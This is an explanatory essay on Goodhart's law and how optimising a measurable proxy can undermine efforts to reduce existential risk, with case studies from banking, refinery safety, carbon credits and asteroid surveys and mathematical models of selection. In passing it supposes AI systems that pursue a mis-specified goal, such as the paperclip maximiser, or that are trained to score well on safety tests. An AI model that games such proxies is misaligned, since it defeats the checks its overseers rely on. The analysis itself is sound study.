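# Goodhart's law and the dangers of optimising for a single goal in managing long-term catastrophic risk

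## The argument and the terms it uses

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart first made it in 1975 about the money supply, and other writers have since applied it to schools, universities, companies and machine learning. Some writers on AI and philanthropy now apply it to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They worry that anyone working to reduce such a risk has to aim at some measurable stand-in, and that aiming at it hard enough could do irreparable damage.

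A government might have £1 billion to spend over ten years on three dangers: a pandemic, a nuclear war and an AI system that escapes human control. Ministers want the money to improve humanity's chances of surviving the next century or two as much as possible, but nobody can measure that improvement directly. No pandemic has ever ended civilisation, so there is no record of how many such pandemics a better vaccine programme prevents. If the century passes without a catastrophe, nobody will know whether the money helped or the danger was always small. Officials therefore turn to things they can estimate or count. They might ask a panel of experts for the probability of each catastrophe and fund whatever lowers the total most per pound. They might rank the threats and pay for work on the top one, or they might count vaccine doses and dismantled warheads. All of these measures are related to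 survival to some degree, but a ministry could improve any of them without making anyone safer.

### Goal, proxy and pressure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes this situation with simple mathematics. A regulator, the paper's term for whoever is in charge, faces a set of possible states of the world, *s*. The regulator's true goal gives each state a value *G(s)*. The regulator does not know enough to act on *G*, so it must choose using a second quantity, *M(s)*, which it can compute. In the simplest version, the regulator picks a threshold *c* and admits only states for which *M(s)* ≥ *c*.

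The goal, *G*, is what the decision-maker cares about, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy, *M*, is the measurable quantity that the decision-maker pursues in its place. The discrepancy is the difference between them for a given option, *M(s)* − *G(s)*. Optimisation pressure is how strongly people or machines select or alter options to score high on the proxy. Raising *c* raises the pressure. A ministry applies little pressure if it rejects only the worst tenth of its bids, and a great deal if it funds only the top bid in a thousand. Paying departments for improving their scores adds another kind of pressure, because it changes the bids themselves.

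Some invented figures show why the discrepancy matters. Suppose a network for detecting new pathogens has a true value of 5 and the expert panel scores it 6, while a programme of bunkers has a true value of 2 and the panel scores it 9. The discrepancies are 1 and 7. A ministry that splits its money evenly between all bids scoring above 5 gets an average true value of 3.5. A ministry that gives everything to the highest-scoring bid funds only the bunkers and gets 2. If the panel had scored both bids accurately, funding only the higher-scoring bid would have given 5, and splitting the money evenly would still have given 3.5, so the more cautious approach would have been worse.

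A discrepancy between a goal and its proxy is harmless on its own. For example, a thermometer that always reads two degrees high still ranks days correctly by temperature. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" more narrowly, for cases where optimisation itself causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, from selecting options that scored well by chance to deliberate gaming of the proxy.

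### From monetary policy to a general saying

The original case was technical. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled joining the Bank of England in 1968 and estimating a demand-for-money function, an equation that predicts how much money people and firms will hold, given their incomes and interest rates. The equation looked quite stable, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broad measure that included interest-bearing deposits (£M3). The Bank used this as one argument for abolishing its direct limits on bank lending, reasoning that if the relationship held, interest rates alone could control the money supply.

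The limits ended in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money grew far faster than the equation predicted, and the function for £M3 broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. The equation for M1 kept working. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the 1975 paper, described running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Goodhart noticed that similar equations had generally performed poorly in other developed countries, and that the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. That observation became what he calls a "jocular footnote" in a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. As Manheim and Garrabrant quote it, a pattern found in past data will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control.

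The British episode is imperfect evidence for the law. Critics at the time blamed loose monetary policy. Goodhart puts much of the blame on the change of rules, which made banks compete so fiercely for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. If he is right, the Bank's reform changed the behaviour that the equation described, and it is hard to say how much the choice of £M3 as an indicator contributed. The pattern across countries is better evidence, though it is reported in a remark rather than a study.

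Most people know a shorter version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the spread of audit in British higher education. Her paper grew out of earlier work by Keith Hoskin on accountability. Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence leaves out the government and the statistics, and it treats a measure as either a target or not, with no degrees in between. Degree matters to the argument about existential risk, which is a claim about what happens as people push harder. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that the term has spread so widely that its meaning may now be ambiguous, and that Campbell's law, on the corruption of social indicators used for decisions, arguably came first.

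### Three ways in which long-horizon risk differs

After the breakdown, officials at the Bank could see that the money supply was growing too fast. Towards the end of 1973 they introduced a new control, the "corset", which restrained the growth of interest-bearing deposits, and Goodhart reports that the growth of £M3 then slowed rapidly. The mistake had done damage, since a property boom had collapsed by then and some smaller banks needed rescue. But the Bank noticed it and acted within two years, and by 1975 its adviser could joke about it. The ministry with £1 billion is worse placed in three respects.

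Work on long-term catastrophic risk gets little or no feedback. Suppose one panel puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 per cent a decade, a rival panel puts it at 5 per cent, and fifty years pass without one. The first panel's estimate implied a probability of about 95 per cent for that outcome (0.99 multiplied by itself five times), and the second's about 77 per cent. Someone who began with even odds between the two panels should now favour the first by roughly 55 to 45. Fifty years of evidence has barely helped to decide between two estimates that differ by a factor of five. Near misses and smaller disasters provide some further information, but somebody has to judge how a small outbreak bears on a civilisation-ending one, and that judgement is itself a proxy.

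Errors can also be irreversible. People usually fix a bad target by trial and error. For example, a hospital that discharges patients too early sees them come back and changes its rule. After an extinction, nobody would be left to make the correction. Most mistakes in a risk budget can still be reversed, however. A ministry that overspends on bunkers this year can move the money next year, and the loss is permanent only if a danger it neglected strikes in the meantime.

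Finally, the relationship between a proxy and its goal drifts, even when nobody is gaming the proxy. A count of warheads may track the danger of nuclear war fairly well under one set of alliances and warning systems and poorly under another. The number of high-security laboratories might be a fair guide to the risk of an engineered pathogen for as long as making one requires such a laboratory. Goodhart's equation is only a loose precedent, since a change of policy helped to break it, but it shows how quickly a carefully estimated relationship can break down. A plan for the next century has to rely on its proxies for fifty times as long as that equation held. Drift also makes the lack of feedback worse, because officials cannot tell from the measure itself when it has stopped being sound.

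### The argument in four premises

Writers rarely set the whole argument out in one place. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Nobody can measure the goal, so decision-makers pursue a proxy.
2. Strong optimisation pressure separates the proxy from the goal.
3. In existential risk, people neither notice the separation nor undo it in time.
4. Milder or plural methods avoid enough of the harm to be worth what they give up.

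If all four hold, people who want to reduce existential risk should not maximise any single measure of it. This conclusion counts most clearly against Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

The first premise is close to uncontroversial, at least for the ministry. The second is an empirical and mathematical claim that may be true of only some proxies. Those two premises are enough to explain why a school's exam results mislead. The third, which rests on the three features above, explains why the harm could be disastrous rather than minor.

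The fourth claim is needed because someone could accept that maximising a proxy is dangerous and still recommend it, on the ground that everything else is worse. The milder methods include satisficing, which means choosing an option that meets a set standard instead of seeking the best one, and pluralism, which lets several aims, models or decision-makers count without any one settling the matter alone. Manheim and Garrabrant offer some support for mildness, since they find that a regulator's extreme intervention in a system can be less effective than a moderate one. But they also observe in a footnote that using multiple metrics follows similar dynamics to using one, so a ministry with five scores may end up distorting all five. Manheim (2022), in *Doing good best isn’t the EA ideal*, makes a different case for pluralism, arguing that individual maximisation is rarely optimal for groups.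 This claim is about how people divide up work, and it could be true even if every measure they used were accurate.

People make the argument in two settings, and evidence from one applies only partly to the other. In the first, human beings choose policies. They apply pressure through budgets, rankings and promotions, but rivals and second thoughts usually slow them down, and they still have some sense of what the measure was for. In the second, engineers give a machine a measurable objective, and a training process adjusts the machine to score well on it. Anything the engineers meant but failed to put into the objective or the training data does not affect the result, and the pressure can go much further. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter in proportion to the power directed at the proxy, which is why they think these effects are especially critical for AI. An experiment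 on a system trained over millions of steps is therefore weak evidence about a committee that meets twice a year. The Bank of England's experience is likewise weak evidence about machines, because the Bank was up against banks with interests of their own, and a machine alone with its objective may face no such opponents.

### Altruists as maximisers

Both settings come up in a dispute within effective altruism, a philosophy and movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In 2022 the movement's online forum, the EA Forum, invited critiques of the movement through its *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest*. One entry, Obasi Shaw's "The Happiness Maximizer" (30 August), calls the movement itself an existential risk. The essay was an early statement of this worry, though a contributor named turchin had already likened effective altruism to the problem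 of aligning AI with human aims in June.

Shaw starts from the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI whose only instruction is to make paperclips and which ends up turning people into them. The disaster happens because the AI's goal differs, even slightly, from what human beings want, and because the AI is powerful enough to achieve it. Shaw thinks that effective altruism already meets the first condition. Its members pursue happiness because they can roughly measure it, but people disagree about what a good world would be, and some of what they value cannot be measured and so can disappear while the measured quantity rises. Shaw thinks the movement does not yet meet the second condition, and that it does real good because it is too weak to do anything drastic. Shaw's remedy is to keep it that way by supporting many rival conceptions of the good, even funding some causes that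 fail the movement's own tests.

The argument's weak point is that it treats a crowd of people as a single maximiser. Shaw's evidence that nobody has the right goal is that effective altruists disagree, for instance about animals and future people, but a movement that disagrees so much is not obviously optimising any one thing. The essay is better read as a warning about what such a movement might do if it became both united and powerful.

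Three days later Holden Karnofsky, a more influential figure and a funder of the movement's central organisation, made a more measured version of the point. "If you're maximizing X, you're asking for trouble by default," Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, because that means setting aside everything else, and effective altruists cannot define or measure their X and disagree deeply about it. Karnofsky thought that the movement mostly avoided the danger, and credited its members' moderation, not its ideas. After FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent donor to the movement, collapsed that November, Karnofsky said that a rewritten essay would be less reassuring on this point.

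Defenders of maximising answer that a bad objective should be replaced with a better one. In the comments under Karnofsky's essay, Nuño Sempere suggested that better evaluation and better expected-value calculations could solve some of these problems, and that people should switch to the calculations once they became good enough. The philosopher Richard Chappell defended the principle of maximising itself, arguing that the harm comes from applying it naively and that a sensible maximiser already has reasons to cooperate, follow wise rules of thumb and allow for being wrong about ethics. Another commenter argued that if blind maximising leads to worse outcomes, that is a good consequentialist argument for making decisions some other way.

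This is a serious reply, and Karnofsky had partly anticipated it. Spreading a correct goal can still do harm, because not everyone who adopts it will apply it well. Chappell could accept that and still say that it doesn't refute the principle. But the ministry's officials never disputed the principle, and would gladly maximise the right thing if they had it.

Guy Raveh asked Sempere why he thought the calculations would ever be good enough, and how he would know if they were. Sempere pointed to the career rankings of 80,000 Hours, an advice organisation, which he said people already follow with their own adjustments and should defer to more as they improve. Raveh replied that this still gave no way to tell, five or ten years on, how much deference was right. Career rankings are also easier to check, because people take the jobs and some of them report back on how it went. A panel that estimates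 the chance of extinction gets no such feedback, so its model can grow more elaborate every year without anyone being able to show that it has become more accurate.

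## Four ways a measure of risk comes apart from the risk

Nuño Sempere replied to Karnofsky that people should build better calculations and then rely on them. How much that would help depends on why a measure fails. Careful estimation can reduce random error, but it does little to stop a factory owner who has learned to game the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore classify failures by their causes. Regressional and extremal failures can happen even when a regulator only chooses between existing options. A causal failure requires the regulator to intervene in the world, and an adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. The four often occur together, which makes real cases harder to classify than invented ones.

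### Regressional failure

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that selecting for a proxy selects "not only for the true goal, but also for the difference" between the two. In their model, *M = G + ε*, where *M* is the proxy, *G* is the true goal and *ε* is a random error drawn from a bell curve. A bid can score very high because it is good or because it has a large error in its favour, and most top bids have some of both. The true value of a winning bid can therefore be expected to be lower than its score.

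This failure can happen even if nobody cheats and nothing in the world changes. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental of the four effects, because every inexact measure produces it. It is also the mildest, at least while the errors follow a bell curve. A higher threshold then still lets in bids that are better on average, so the ministry should still fund the top bid but expect less from it than the panel predicted. The ministry can reduce the disappointment by using a more accurate measure or by marking down high scores, with larger markdowns when the scores are noisier.

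*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique of the classification, questions whether this first type belongs in it, since the original law does not seem to have been about noise. This objection is fair, because Goodhart blamed the failure of the Bank of England's equation on a change in how banks behaved, not on the Bank's choice of a lucky estimate. In the regressional model, the equation linking score to value stays the same however high the threshold goes. The other three types are closer to what people usually fear when they cite the law, because in each of them the relationship between score and value breaks down.

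### Extremal failure: bank risk models before 2008

Extremal failure happens when selection pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a world where the measure is extreme may differ greatly from the ordinary worlds where people saw it follow the goal.

Sometimes the true relationship is the same everywhere, but people have learned only a simplified version of it. Suppose the benefit of a stockpile of size *s* is really 10*s* − *s*², and officials have only ever seen stockpiles between 0 and 1. In that range the benefit is close to the straight line 10*s*, with an error of at most a tenth of the predicted value. An official who trusts the line and builds a stockpile of 10 expects a benefit of 100, but the true benefit peaks at a size of 5 and falls back to zero at 10.

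In other cases, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes at a boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as *G = M + x* up to some value *a* of the measure, and *G = M + y* above it. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. These errors all go in the same direction, unlike random noise, so averaging more readings from the ordinary range does not remove them.

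Before 2008 banks made both mistakes with value-at-risk, or VaR, which was then the standard measure of the risk on their trading positions. To calculate it, a bank works out how much a position would have gained or lost on each day of a recent period. The 99 per cent VaR is the loss that the position would have exceeded on only one day in a hundred. A year has about 250 trading days, so a figure based on one year of data depends on the two or three worst days, and after a calm year even those losses are fairly small. The *Turner Review*, the UK Financial Services Authority's 2009 analysis of the crisis, warns that using short observation periods and assuming that gains and losses follow a bell curve can together lead banks to badly underestimate the chance of extreme losses. Regulators had nevertheless used VaR to decide how much capital banks must hold against their trading.

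The Swiss bank UBS lost more than most banks. Its investment bank packaged American mortgage securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which divide the claims on a pool of loans into slices. The bottom slice absorbs losses first and the top, or "super senior", slice absorbs them last. Super senior slices had the highest credit rating, AAA, but paid so little that outside investors were hard to find, so UBS kept the slices.

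The top slice of a pool loses value only when losses exceed what the lower slices can absorb. Suppose the lower slices absorb the first 10 per cent of the pool's losses. In years when losses run at 3 or 6 per cent, the top slice loses nothing and its record looks as good as a government bond's. If losses reach 20 per cent, it loses about a ninth of its value. Data from the good years contain no sign of this risk. The *Turner Review* notes that rating agencies were applying their techniques to new kinds of security that had no historical record.

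The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's report on UBS's losses, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), describes how the measure shaped what the bank bought. UBS regarded its super senior CDOs as "VaR neutral", so they required little capital and did not appear in key internal risk reports. They earned so little that only a very large holding was worthwhile, and most business lines had no limit on the nominal amount. The board also wanted the investment bank to catch up with its competitors without taking much more risk. Under those rules, the easiest way to grow was to hold more assets with low measured risk. UBS's super senior holding reached about $50 billion before the crisis. The bank wrote off about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, including about $21.7 billion on those CDOs.

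UBS used stress tests as well as VaR, and its top executives relied mainly on the stress tests, which estimate what a bank would lose in a bad scenario. But staff built the scenarios from historical statistics and discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic, so the stress tests missed the same risks as VaR. The bank's own researchers were publishing gloomy analyses of subprime mortgages by early 2007, but even they did not expect AAA securities to suffer losses.

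There was also a causal failure. The *Turner Review* points out that risk to the whole system may be highest when measured risk is lowest, because a low reading encourages everyone to take larger positions. The ratings had an adversarial element too. HousingWire's *Moody's, S&P influenced by Wall Street, Senate finds* reports that, after an 18-month inquiry, US Senate investigators blamed conflicts of interest as well as outdated models. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (Raiter, 2010), testimony by a former head of mortgage ratings at Standard & Poor's, puts weak oversight of the agencies first among the reasons they misjudged new mortgage products. At UBS, though, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for the sake of bonuses, or that risk controllers had looked away. UBS is a better example of extremal failure than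 the ratings industry because its managers and risk controllers believed the numbers.

The Financial Services Authority called for a fundamental review of capital rules based on VaR. In July 2009 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, told banks to add a second VaR figure calculated from a year of severe market stress. *VaR Is From Mars, Capital Is From Venus* (2009), published by MSCI, a company that sells risk models, disputed some of the regulator's reasons and argued that short-term risk measures still had a role in setting capital. VaR may well describe an ordinary day's trading adequately, but the trouble came from using it to decide how much of an untested asset to hold.

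A stressed figure only extends the tested range to the worst year on record. The Swiss commission mentions a cruder remedy, a ceiling on the nominal size of the holdings, which it thought would have counterbalanced the weakness in the measure. The ceiling costs the bank some profit if the assets are safe, but it works even if the model is wrong. Estimating the chance of extinction is harder than the problem UBS had, because no data cover the event itself. Even the first estimate is an extrapolation, before anyone has optimised anything.

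### Causal failure: injury rates at BP

On 23 March 2005 an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, BP commissioned an independent review of safety at its American refineries, chaired by the former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had greatly improved personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents that mostly hurt one worker at a time. BP then took the falling injury rate as a sign that it was also managing process safety acceptably, meaning the prevention of leaks, excess pressure, corrosion and equipment failures that can kill many people at once. The panel concluded that this had created "a false sense of confidence".

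The mechanism Manheim and Garrabrant call causal fits this best. When a proxy is only indirectly connected to the goal, they write, "intervening can change the relationship" between them. They describe three versions. A regulator might act on something that influences both the proxy and the goal. For example, a teacher who trains pupils in general exam technique weakens the link between their marks on two different tests. The regulator might also fix a variable that lies between the goal and the proxy, which breaks the connection, or set the proxy directly, like a teacher who changes the marks.

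Injury rates and process safety plausibly share a cause. Refineries with disciplined managers tend to have fewer falls and fewer leaks, so someone could learn something about leaks by counting falls, provided nobody has pushed the refineries to improve either number. But a company can lower its injury rate with better footwear and stricter driving rules, which do nothing for a corroded pipe. The rate then mainly reflects those changes. The error comes from intervening to lower the rate, and an inspector who only looked for refineries with low rates would not create it. In an extremal failure, by contrast, picking the highest scorer is enough. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a causal failure does not require uncertainty. Someone who understands exactly how wind behaves can still spoil a site by building so many windmills that they slow the wind.

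The injury rate also responded to the wrong events. Falls happen often enough to produce a new figure every month, which appeals to a manager who wants to see progress. Major accidents are much rarer. A refinery that should expect one every thirty years has about an 84 per cent chance of getting through any five years without one. If neglect triples the danger to one every ten years, the chance is still about 59 per cent. As the panel warned, years without a process accident do not show that all is well and may breed complacency.

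The case has some gaps as evidence for Goodhart's law. Under its charter from BP, the panel could not assign blame or look for the specific causes of the explosion, so its finding concerns how the company read its data at five refineries. The panel's summary offers no evidence that injury rates had ever tracked process safety at BP. If they never had, the measure was bad from the start, and optimisation did not cause its failure. BP also had information besides the injury rate, since Texas City had already had two fatal incidents in 2004. The report does establish that a large company substantially improved a safety number, was reassured by it, and was wrong about the danger that could kill the most people.

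Officials responded by asking for measures closer to the danger. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP to adopt new safety indicators, improve its incident reporting and appoint a director with expertise in process safety. The Department of Energy (2007) passed the panel's lessons on to its own facilities. These were recommendations, not new legal limits, but they suggest what prevention looks like. The panel found that BP was late in meeting its own standards on equipment inspections, critical alarms, emergency shutdown devices and the investigation of near misses. Unlike twisted ankles, overdue inspections can contribute to an explosion, so a manager who reduces the backlog will usually reduce the danger too. The exception is a manager who clears the backlog with careless inspections, which would be an adversarial failure.

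### Adversarial failure: paying factories to destroy their waste

Manheim and Garrabrant describe an adversarial failure as one in which "an agent with different goals than the regulator causes the collapse". They divide these failures by whether the regulator has given the agent a reason to care about the measure.

An agent can exploit a measure even if the measure offers it no reward. In their model, the regulator scores options by *M*ᵣ = *G*ᵣ + *X*, where *X* is an error that averages zero. The agent knows this and selects options that score well on *M*ₐ = *G*ₐ × *X*, its own goal multiplied by the regulator's error. Across all options, *M*ₐ is uncorrelated with *G*ₐ because positive and negative errors cancel out. But the regulator then keeps the options with a high *M*ᵣ, which tend to have a positive *X*, and among those options a high *M*ₐ goes with a high *G*ₐ. A contractor could do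 this to the ministry without interfering in the expert panel's choice, by putting forward only bids that suit the contractor and that the panel is likely to overrate.

If the regulator rewards an agent for raising the measure, the agent pursues the measure as well as its original goal, and looks for ways to raise it by changing things the regulator had treated as fixed. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

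The carbon market provides a documented equivalent. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), companies in developing countries could earn credits for cutting greenhouse gases and sell them to industrialised countries. Some of these companies made HCFC-22, an ozone-depleting refrigerant whose production creates a waste gas, HFC-23. Under the protocol, HFC-23 counted as 11,700 times as potent as carbon dioxide, so burning a tonne could earn 11,700 credits. In 2005 the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate secretariat, estimated that destroying the gas cost less than $0.50 per credit and that existing plants could generate more than 100 million credits a year.

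Suppose a plant makes 3 tonnes of waste with every 100 tonnes of refrigerant and earns about 35,000 credits by destroying all the waste. If its engineers let the waste rise to 4 tonnes, it earns about 47,000 credits from the same amount of refrigerant. Its owner can also earn more credits by running the plant longer, which produces more refrigerant and more waste. The Öko-Institut (2005), a German environmental institute, warned early on that companies might build new plants purely for the credits. In one of its calculations, the credits brought in about $4.50 per kilogram of refrigerant, more than twice what the refrigerant cost to make.

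As a safeguard, the rules capped credits based on each plant's past output of refrigerant. Carbon Market Watch's *AM0001 Revision request* (2010), which asked for changes to the crediting method, reported that annual output very often just matched or exceeded the amount eligible for credits. The campaign group EIA (2010) added that output at several plants had been lower or more variable before they could earn credits, and that two plants had produced waste at a lower rate in periods when they could not claim any. The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, defended the method. Campaigners have reasons to pick striking examples, but *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) also found, using data from the registered projects, that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for destroying it.

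EIA's *Subsidies for super greenhouse gas manufacture must be eliminated* counted about 260 million HFC-23 credits since 2005, for which buyers had paid several billion euros. In November 2011, Mongabay's *Carbon credit market for HFC-23 racked by fraud* reported that the CDM had proposed cutting the allowable credits by two-thirds, and that campaigners thought this too little. At $10 a credit, a plant left with a third of its credits would still collect more than six times its costs. Such a cut could stop the gaming if it lowered the ceiling on how much waste can earn credits, because waste above the ceiling would earn nothing. If every tonne instead earned a third as much, producing extra waste would still be profitable. The European Union went further and stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013. EIA wanted manufacturers to destroy the gas at their own expense, which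 would have removed the reward.

This does not prove that the scheme made the climate worse, because the plants did destroy the gas, and some of it would otherwise have gone into the atmosphere. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) point out that the net effect depends on how far excess credits outweighed cautious rules that gave some projects fewer credits than they had earned. The count of tonnes destroyed may even have been exact, but the regulators wanted less warming than there would have been without the scheme, and no meter can measure that difference.

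More accurate measurement would not have helped here, and it might have made payments to the worst offenders more exact. Effective remedies change what the agent gains or what it can alter. A regulator can stop paying by the unit, fix the baseline using data from before the scheme, or keep part of the measure secret. But secrecy does not suit a public market well, because companies need to know what will earn a credit before they invest.

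"Adversarial" is a broad category, which the online critique of the classification also objects to. It includes both a factory manager who lets the waste rate drift upwards and a hostile state that hides warheads from inspectors, though the two have little in common. Others, including Mateusz in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, have proposed different classifications. But the category is still useful, because if the ministry knows that someone is responding to the measure, it can expect past data on how well the measure performed to be a poor guide to how it will perform once money depends on it.

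### A target that worked

In 1998 NASA agreed with the US Congress to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than one kilometre across, which are large enough for an impact to have global consequences. This target, known as the Spaceguard goal, grew out of a 1991 congressional bill and a 1992 survey report (The Register, 2011). By September 2011 astronomers had found 911 of these asteroids, and NASA's *WISE Revises Numbers of Asteroids Near Earth* announced that the agency had met the goal. According to NASA, none of the 911 threatens Earth in the next few centuries.

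Politicians set this single numerical target, and an agency with every reason to report success pursued it for thirteen years. On a crude reading of Goodhart's law, it should have gone wrong. Examining each mechanism in turn shows why it did not.

Asteroids do not respond to targets. Counting them does not change their orbits, and nobody can make new ones to get credit for finding them. NASA could in principle have gamed the figure, because the percentage found depends on an estimate of how many asteroids there are, and a lower estimate raises the percentage. The estimate did fall, from about 1,000 to 981, but the 911 asteroids found would still be 91 per cent of 1,000, so the result did not depend on the revision.

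The lower estimate also had good support. It came from WISE, an infrared space telescope that detected asteroids in the same way whether or not anyone had found them before. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects*, the paper on the survey, extrapolated from 428 near-Earth asteroids to a total of 981 large ones, give or take 19. A uniform sample like this can show how many asteroids earlier searches missed. Managers at BP and UBS had no comparable check on the figures that reassured them.

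The count is also close to the goal. To add an asteroid to the catalogue, astronomers have to observe it well enough to work out its path and whether it will hit Earth. Amy Mainzer, who led the survey, told VOA that knowing the orbits means "we can predict that they are no longer hazardous to Earth". If one of the 911 had been on course for Earth, though, the discovery would have saved people only if they could have acted on the warning. But no one can improve the count without adding to what people know, which is not true of an injury rate.

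Searching further also didn't create unfamiliar conditions in which the measure might fail, because the same laws of motion apply to the nine-hundredth asteroid as to the ninth. Some of the seventy or so still missing are probably harder to see than the ones astronomers found first, so each further discovery takes more work. These diminishing returns don't make the measure less reliable.

The Spaceguard goal did leave out smaller asteroids. The same survey estimated that there are about 20,500 near-Earth asteroids more than 100 metres across, any one of which could destroy a city. A programme could have met the goal fully while ignoring the smaller ones. This was a reasonable limit for an agency concerned with the survival of civilisation, but anyone who took "93 per cent found" to mean asteroids of all sizes would have made much the same mistake as BP.

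### Which risks suit a target

Strong pressure to improve a proxy does not always separate it from its goal, so the second premise of the argument against maximising holds for only some measures of risk. Whether it holds depends mainly on whether people can improve the number without doing the work it stands for. An astronomer who wants a higher count has to find more asteroids, whereas a factory owner who wanted more credits could make more waste.

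Whether anything in the system reacts to being measured matters nearly as much. Natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes do not. A natural pandemic is an intermediate case, because the virus does not react but a government afraid of travel bans may report fewer cases than it has. Nuclear war and engineered pathogens involve people who would benefit from defeating the measure. With AI, there are also companies that want to pass safety tests and systems that developers train to score well.

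A target is also safer when the people pursuing it stay within the range where someone has tested the measure, and when someone can check it with an independent survey before the disaster. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation that people should be able to avoid. That seems about right for a bank with decades of price data, where someone has to impose a limit on size and stick to it. But the ministry has no tested range for the end of civilisation, so it would not know where to set the limit.

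The ministry can still use targets for parts of the job. For example, it could aim for 90 per cent of high-security laboratories to pass a surprise inspection each year, carried out by people whom the laboratories do not pay. Officials can check that number, and it is fairly closely related to preventing accidental leaks. But it does not cover undeclared laboratories, so officials would be wrong to treat it as a measure of overall pandemic risk, and even more wrong to move money out of intelligence work because the inspections were going well.

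## When pursuing a proxy is harmless, useless or harmful

A ministry that wants to stop optimising a measure before it becomes misleading needs some idea of where that point lies. In the past few years several researchers have studied this mathematically. Most had machine learning in mind, but their models apply equally well to a committee choosing between bids. The results depend on the kind of error in the measure. With some kinds, the strictest possible selection is close to ideal, and with others it achieves nothing or does great damage.

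El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, set out the model that most of these results share. It is the threshold model described earlier, with the score written as *M = G + D*, where *D* is the discrepancy. The quantity of interest is the average of *G* among the options that remain as the threshold *m* rises. Nobody in this model alters the options, so it largely doesn't cover BP's injury rate or the factories that made extra waste gas.

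### Four outcomes

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts the results by what happens to the average goal and to the correlation between proxy and goal among the surviving options as the threshold rises towards the highest possible score. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1.

- No Goodhart: the correlation stays positive, and the average goal climbs to its maximum.
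- Benign Goodhart: the correlation fades to zero, but the average goal still climbs to its maximum.
- Weak Goodhart: the average goal gets stuck somewhere below its maximum.
- Strong Goodhart: the average goal falls to its minimum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang earlier used "weak" for a correlation that reaches zero and "strong" for one that turns negative. The two sets of definitions differ on one important case, described below.

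### Bell curves

Suppose that *G* and *D* both follow bell curves centred on zero. Let *a* be the variance of the goal (its average squared distance from the centre) and *b* the variance of the discrepancy. Let *c* be the covariance between them, which is positive if the panel tends to overrate good options and negative if it tends to underrate them. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, for a high threshold *m*, the surviving options have an average goal close to

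*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

The top of the fraction measures how much the proxy and the goal vary together, and the bottom is the variance of the proxy. The fraction is therefore the part of each extra point of score that reflects real value.

If *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the fraction is 0.8. The proxy has a variance of 5 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 2.24. The top 1 per cent of any bell curve lie on average 2.67 standard deviations above the centre, so the top 1 per cent of options by score average about 5.96 on the proxy. Their average on the goal is 0.8 times that, or 4.77, and the other 1.19 is luck. If the ministry could have selected on the goal itself, its top 1 per cent would have averaged 5.33, so selecting on the proxy achieves about nine-tenths of the possible gain. Stricter selection raises the average further, to 7.08 on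 the goal for the top one in ten thousand by score.

In this benign case, the correlation still falls, from 0.89 across all the options to 0.53 among the top 1 per cent and about 0.4 among the top one in ten thousand. The top options have such similar scores that the differences between them reveal little about which is better. An official who checked whether scores predicted results among funded projects would find a weak relationship, and might wrongly conclude that the measure had stopped working, when it had already kept the bad projects out.

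Overrating good options can improve the results of selection even though it lowers the fraction. If *c* rises to 1, the fraction drops from 0.8 to 0.71, but the scores also spread out. If the ministry still funds the top 1 per cent, its projects now average 5.04 on the goal instead of 4.77. The fraction misses this gain because it compares options with the same score. Higher scores go with lower value only when the covariance is below −*a*, and then they do so across the whole range, so the measure is bad even before anyone optimises it.

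### Heavy tails

Bell curves have thin tails. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online essay on the same model, points out that fewer than 1 per cent of values at least four standard deviations above the centre are also at least five above it. Extreme values are far more common in heavy-tailed distributions. One example is a power law, where a value above 100 is as likely to exceed 200 as a value above 10 is to exceed 20.

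When an option's true value and the error in its score both follow bell curves, an option with a very high score is most likely fairly good with a fairly large error, because two moderately rare events are more probable than one extremely rare one. When both have heavy tails, a very high score most likely comes from just one of them being enormous. If the error has the heavier tail, it is nearly always the enormous one.

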